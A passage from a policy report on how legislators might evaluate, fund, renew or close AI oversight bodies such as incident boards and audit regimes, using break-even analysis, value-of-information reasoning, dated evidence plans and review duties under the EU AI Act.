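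An evaluator judging the board in its first three years would therefore have judged a body that was still learning its job. There were also only three cases, each about a different kind of failure. An AI incident board may likewise never have enough cases to compare statistically, which is a reason to collect evidence about each case as it happens, such as dated drafts, requests for records and companies' replies.

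### What the bodies that changed behaviour had in common

Supporters of inspection most often recommend unannounced visits, consequences for bad findings, and independence from the inspected organisation, but studies support some of these features more strongly than others.

| Body | Surprise visits | Consequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal OSHA | Yes | Fines | 3% fewer serious injuries among workplaces that the lottery chose, perhaps 9% per inspection |
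| Cal/OSHA | Yes | Fines | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Indonesian road auditors | No | Findings made public in the village, possible prosecution | Missing spending about eight points lower |
| South African hospital accreditors | No | Refusal of accreditation at most | Compliance 30 points higher, little change in care |
| English hospital inspectors | Partly | Notices that required repairs | No detectable effect on infections |
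| Monitors of detention | The best ones, yes | Mainly publicity | Less torture, by association |
| Complaints bodies for torture | Not applicable | Varied | No detectable effect |

The best-supported factor is whether a bad finding has consequences. OSHA, Cal/OSHA, the Indonesian auditors and the regulator behind Gujarat's reformed pollution audits could all attach serious consequences to a bad finding. The South African accreditors could not, and care in their hospitals barely changed. The English inspectors don't fit this pattern neatly, because they could demand repairs but had no visible effect. Either that power wasn't enough or the other campaigns against infection hid its effect.

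Surprise inspections seem to matter when the inspected organisation can change the evidence before a visit, as it often can with software but rarely with a finished road. Nearly all these bodies, including those with no clear effect, were independent of the organisations they inspected, so comparing them can't show how much independence matters. Only the Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the inspector, and it changed several other things at the same time.

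Four effective bodies are also too few to show what makes a body effective. Suppose 70% of inspection bodies have some feature that makes no difference. The chance that all four effective ones have it is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Someone who looked through eight such independent features would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that all four share. The comparison is also biased towards bodies that are easy to study, with many sites, good records and an agency willing to use a lottery.

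An AI audit body could test one of these features by warning a company before checking a random half of its controls and checking the other half without notice. If clearly more controls failed in the unannounced half, the company was tidying up before visits. The auditor's contract would have to allow unannounced checks, and under the Accord each company negotiates its own contract.

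## When should a body be kept, changed or closed if its effect is still unknown?

Legislators set a new board's budget every year, long before anyone can measure how much harm it prevents. They can still work out how much harm it would need to prevent to justify its cost, and judge whether that is plausible.

### Break-even analysis

Suppose an incident board costs $30 million a year, and each year brings a 5% chance of an incident that does $5 billion of damage. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has a reliable estimate of either the chance or the damage. The expected loss is 0.05 × $5 billion, or $250 million a year. The share of this loss that the board must prevent to cover its cost is

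break-even reduction = yearly cost / (yearly chance × damage) = 30 / 250 = 12%

If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is $25 million a year, which is less than the board's budget. Even a board that eliminated the risk would not pay for itself. The table gives the break-even reduction for other assumptions.

| Yearly chance of the incident | $1 billion of damage | $5 billion | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
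| 0.5% | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough | 12% |
| 1% | No reduction is enough | 60% | 6% |
| 5% | 60% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% | 0.3% |

People who can't choose between two rows should average the chances. Someone who thinks 0.5% and 5% are equally likely should use 2.75%, which gives a break-even reduction of about 22%.

To cut the risk by 12%, a board that can only make recommendations would have to do better than OSHA, which can fine employers and, by the best estimate, reduces serious injuries by about 9% per inspected workplace. However, a good recommendation could reach every developer at once. The board may also achieve nothing unless all five steps in its theory of change hold. If the chance of that is one in three, it must cut the risk by about 37% when they do hold to break even. New boards also need time to learn. If this one achieves nothing in its first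 two years, it must cut the risk by 20% in each of the next three to break even over five years.

US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to do these assessments in Circular A-4. OMB rescinded the 2023 edition in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 edition recommends break-even (or threshold) analysis when an agency can't put a number on important benefits.

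A board that issues no regulations is closer to a spending programme, which Circular A-94 covers. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, OMB director Vought (2025) brought back the 1992 edition. Under that edition, agencies are to estimate expected values and test how the result changes with the assumptions. They also discount future benefits at 7% a year, so a dollar of harm prevented five years from now counts as about 71 cents. Both circulars apply to agencies, and Congress can create a board without this analysis.

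The method has four important gaps:

- **Costs to companies.** If developers spend $45 million a year answering the board's requests, the total cost is $75 million and the break-even reduction rises to 30%.
- **Harms that are hard to price.** A wrongly scored child in a welfare system may lose a great deal without adding much to a damage estimate.
- **Better uses of the money.** A board can pass the test and still prevent less harm than the same $30 million would if an evaluation institute spent it on testing.
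- **Extreme losses.** A one in a thousand chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, so a board would only have to cut it by 0.3%. Almost any board could claim that, including a badly run one. For risks like these, it is more useful to compare possible bodies with each other than to ask whether one of them breaks even.

### When is another study worth paying for?

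A study is valuable to a decision-maker only if its result could change the decision. Its value is the expected gain from deciding after the study minus the expected gain from deciding now.

Suppose a board costs $30 million a year and, if effective, cuts the $250 million expected annual loss by 30%, or $75 million. An effective board then produces a net gain of $45 million a year, and an ineffective one wastes $30 million a year. The board is worth keeping if the chance that it is effective is above 40%. At 50%, keeping it would produce an average net gain of $7.5 million a year.

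Now suppose a study at the end of the first year can show whether the board delivers its work well. As before, assume that 90% of effective boards and 50% of ineffective ones do. Good delivery raises the chance that the board is effective to 64%, so legislators keep it. Poor delivery lowers the chance to 17%, so they close it. The study raises the average gain from $7.5 million to $12.75 million a year. That adds about $21 million over the next four years, while the study might cost $1 million.

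A study is worth much less if ineffective boards can pass it by producing paperwork. If 80% of them could, its value over the four years would fall to about $3 million.

If the yearly chance of an incident were 20%, the same study couldn't change the decision, though it might still show what to repair. An effective board would then save $300 million a year, so the board would be worth keeping with even a 10% chance of being effective, and a finding of poor delivery would still leave a 17% chance. If the yearly chance of an incident were 0.5%, the study couldn't justify keeping the board, because even a perfect board would cost more than it saved. A study also can't help if it reports after the decision, as would a comparison of incident counts that needs 11 years of data on each side.

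A board that is probably ineffective can also deserve another year, but only if someone is studying whether it works. At a 35% chance of being effective, a board loses an average of $3.75 million a year. If one more year of study would settle the question, legislators could accept that loss, keep the board only if it proved effective, and gain an average of $63 million over the following four years. A less decisive study would also justify the wait.

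### Should evidence come before action?

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued for waiting in its essay *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Oversight bodies are easier to create than to remove, which is one good reason for caution. American research ethics boards, for example, became nearly universal before anyone had tested whether they protect people. An AI audit regime could become permanent in the same way, especially if auditors depend on its fees and large developers find that it burdens their smaller rivals more than it burdens them.

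Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They think AI regulation should begin with measures that help people identify and study the risks. They list 15 such measures and find that seven jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK and the United States, could do much more.

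The historical comparison shows that an industry can demand evidence as a delaying tactic, but not that AI's sceptics are wrong. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was already strong by the mid-1960s, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe is still a matter of judgement.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should use scientific evidence and also help to generate it, for example through testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave the state's governor similar advice, including that the state set up a system for reporting harmful events. California's reporting law followed later that year.

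This middle position fits incident boards well. Nobody can have evidence of a board's effect before the board exists, and its investigations would help show whether the yearly chance of a disaster is closer to 5% or 0.5%. Casper and colleagues therefore seem right about bodies that mainly collect information. The case for waiting is stronger for a body that can block or delay a product, because its mistakes do more harm. A government that promises to act while building evidence has to start collecting it on the first day, or it will end up without evidence, as the ethics boards did.

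Someone must also decide when the evidence is good enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference do part of this job, drawing on the example of the international panel that assesses climate science. This would bring in expertise, but many of the conference's participants work for AI companies, so the conference would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

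### A dated plan for an incident board

Suppose Congress creates an incident board in 2027, and it opens on 1 January 2028. The plan below lists what evidence would be due and what would count as failure. Its thresholds are proposals, and Congress or an outside evaluator should settle and publish them before the board opens.

| Deadline | Evidence due | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
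| 31 December 2027, before launch | Theory of change; rules for which incidents qualify; a record of incidents in 2026 and 2027 from sources other than the board; forecasts for the next five years; a contract with an outside evaluator | The evaluator has no right to see the board's case list, or nobody has collected the earlier incidents |
| 31 December 2028, after one year | Every qualifying incident, with a reason for each one the board declined; time taken to get logs; refused requests; a practice case whose cause the evaluator already knows | The board has published no report, got complete logs in fewer than half of its cases, or missed the cause in the practice case |
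| 31 December 2030, after three years | Six investigations, drawn at random, that a second team repeats; uptake of recommendations, weighted by risk; a study of what caused the three most important changes at developers | The second team rejects the board's main finding in three or more of the six, or all three changes would probably have happened anyway |
| 31 December 2032, after five years | How often investigated failures recurred, compared with similar ones that the board left out by lottery; blocked escape attempts, compared with the forecasts; a new break-even calculation | The evidence rules out a reduction as large as the break-even figure, even on assumptions that favour the board |

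The third row's threshold of three in six separates good boards from bad ones fairly well. If the board's main finding is right 90% of the time and the second team makes no mistakes, the board has less than a 2% chance of failing. If the main finding is right only half the time, that chance rises to about 66%.

The list of failures leaves out a major incident because one would be almost no evidence against the board, although newspapers would probably treat it as proof that the board had failed. If the yearly chance of a $5 billion incident is 5% without a board, the chance of at least one in five years is about 23%. With a board that cuts the yearly risk by 12%, enough to break even, it is about 20%.

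Good boards will sometimes fail a test by bad luck. If a good board has a 10% chance of failing at each of the four dates, it has about a 34% chance of failing at least once. The first failure should therefore lead to a repair and a new test a year later. If the board fails the same test twice in a row, closure should be the default.

What to repair depends on the failure:

- If companies refuse to hand over logs, Congress should strengthen the board's powers.
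- If companies ignore accurate findings, Congress could require them to reply in public or give a regulator the job of following up.
- If the second team rejects the findings, the board needs new investigators.
- If better safeguards elsewhere cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion incident below 0.6%, the board should close or merge with another body, even if its work is excellent.

The evaluator should also check whether the board had a fair chance to do its work. The president would appoint the five members of Senator Markey's proposed board and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. If confirmations took a year, an empty case list in December 2028 would be weak evidence about how well the board's investigators work. In that case, the deadlines should run from the day the board had enough members to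 open a case.

### Who should do the evaluating?

A national audit office is the best choice to run the plan. In the United States this is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and has a legal right to agencies' records. Federal law already makes it responsible for evaluating and auditing the NTSB. GAO has also reviewed the Cyber Safety Review Board, and reported in April 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security had not documented its actions on proposals to improve the board's operations. That review was useful, but it concerned management, and audit offices are often better at checking procedures than at estimating effects. An audit office would also have no obvious way to examine work done under a private contract, so GAO could not simply inspect the auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord.

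An inspector general works inside a department and can reach its records quickly. A board inside CISA would come under the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. Inspectors general are politically vulnerable because the president can remove them, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 at once. The Transportation Department's inspector general may review the NTSB's finances and business operations but not its investigations. An AI board could copy this division so that someone can check its spending without pressing investigators to change a finding.

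Academic teams have the best record of measuring effects. They ran the Gujarat and OSHA studies with agencies that shared their data. But they are slow; the OSHA paper, for example, appeared 13 years after the last inspection list it used. They also depend on the agency's goodwill, so the law that creates a board should guarantee them access and let them publish without the board's approval.

The board will always have the most current data, and it should record every case, request and reply but not grade them. NTSB staff do classify the responses to their own recommendations, though this works tolerably because outsiders can read the replies. A sensible division would be for the AI board to keep the records, GAO to check that it follows the plan, and academics to run the lottery and study causes. Congress should fund the evaluation separately so that the board can't cut the budget of an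 evaluator it dislikes.

Legislators can also question a young body directly. The Senate's homeland security committee did so in its January 2024 hearing *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), less than two years after that board started work. A hearing can force officials to explain themselves in public, but it doesn't measure anything, and senators need an evaluator's findings to ask good questions.

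### Reviews that the law already requires

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act sets out a detailed schedule of reviews. The European Commission's *Article 112* gives the text from before the July 2026 amendments, so readers should check its dates against the amended Act.

| Deadline | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| 2 August 2028 | How the AI Office works, and whether it needs more powers or resources |
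| 2 August 2028, then every four years | The supervision and governance system, among other things |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Whether voluntary codes of conduct work |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement of the Act |

Setting dates in advance is good practice, but the schedule has weaknesses. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so in 2028 the Commission will be evaluating itself. The law expressly requires it to publish the 2029 report on the whole Act, but requires it only to send the report on the AI Office to the European Parliament and the Council. For the 2028 review of supervision, Article 112 singles out national authorities' resources, the fines they impose, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market, none of which measures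 whether people are safer.

The amendments, known as the Omnibus, leave the first reviews with less evidence. They postpone the rules for one group of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The reviewers in 2028 will therefore have eight months of experience with the first set of rules and none with the second.

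The amendments also give the AI Office more power over some AI systems, broadly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Office can inspect business premises, order companies to preserve data, appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties. It must also publish its decisions, including those that close an investigation without finding a violation. When a national authority asks it to act, it has four months to say whether it will. An evaluator could therefore count how many investigations ended with a violation found and how often the Office met the four-month deadline.

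A review schedule doesn't stop legislators from changing a law before anyone has reviewed it. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, says the bans address real harms but were rushed, and that legislators should have used the Article 112 process. That process might have produced better wording, but it works through yearly assessments, and legislators had a fair reason not to wait for one while people were suffering serious harm.

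Review duties are weaker elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute has operated without a statute, so no law sets a date for evaluating it. Its own leaders provided the account of its first year, and there appears to be no public outside evaluation of its effect on developers. The National Audit Office could do one because the institute is part of a government department.

In the United States, the ROOT CAUSE Act would have Congress regularly oversee its board, according to ExecutiveGov. The FRONTIER Act is more specific and would have GAO report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the developers they audit, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Auditor independence was one of the conditions that mattered in Gujarat, but a report on it wouldn't show whether the audits find real faults.

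### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, closes a body unless legislators vote to renew it. Texas has applied this rule to most of its state agencies since 1977, usually on a 12-year cycle, and a commission reviews each agency before the vote. A sunset clause is attractive for a new AI board because a useless one would close by default. EU law often uses the opposite default. The European Commission's powers to adjust parts of the AI Act last five years and renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

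A body that needs periodic renewal can expire for reasons unrelated to its performance. Until July 2023, CISA inspected security at high-risk chemical plants under a programme that Congress had to keep renewing. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. Suppose there is a 30% chance at each renewal that Congress fails to act, however good the board is. A board that needs renewing every three years would then have about a one in three chance (0.7³) of surviving three renewals.

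A short expiry date is particularly risky for a board that needs several years to learn its job. The board would also have trouble hiring good investigators if it might soon close, and a company could fight a subpoena in court until the board no longer existed.

Expiry dates can also limit restrictions on oversight. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an early draft of the FRONTIER Act's parent bill would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. The expiry date would have reduced the harm from a mistake. But overriding state laws would also have stopped states from producing the evidence Congress needed to decide on renewal.

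The imaginary board's expiry date should come after the five-year evidence is due, for example on 31 December 2033. That would give Congress a year to read the evaluation and vote. If the evaluation is late, the board should automatically continue for one more year, so nobody can close it by delaying the report. The law should also let open investigations finish and move the board's records to the National Archives, so any later board could use them.
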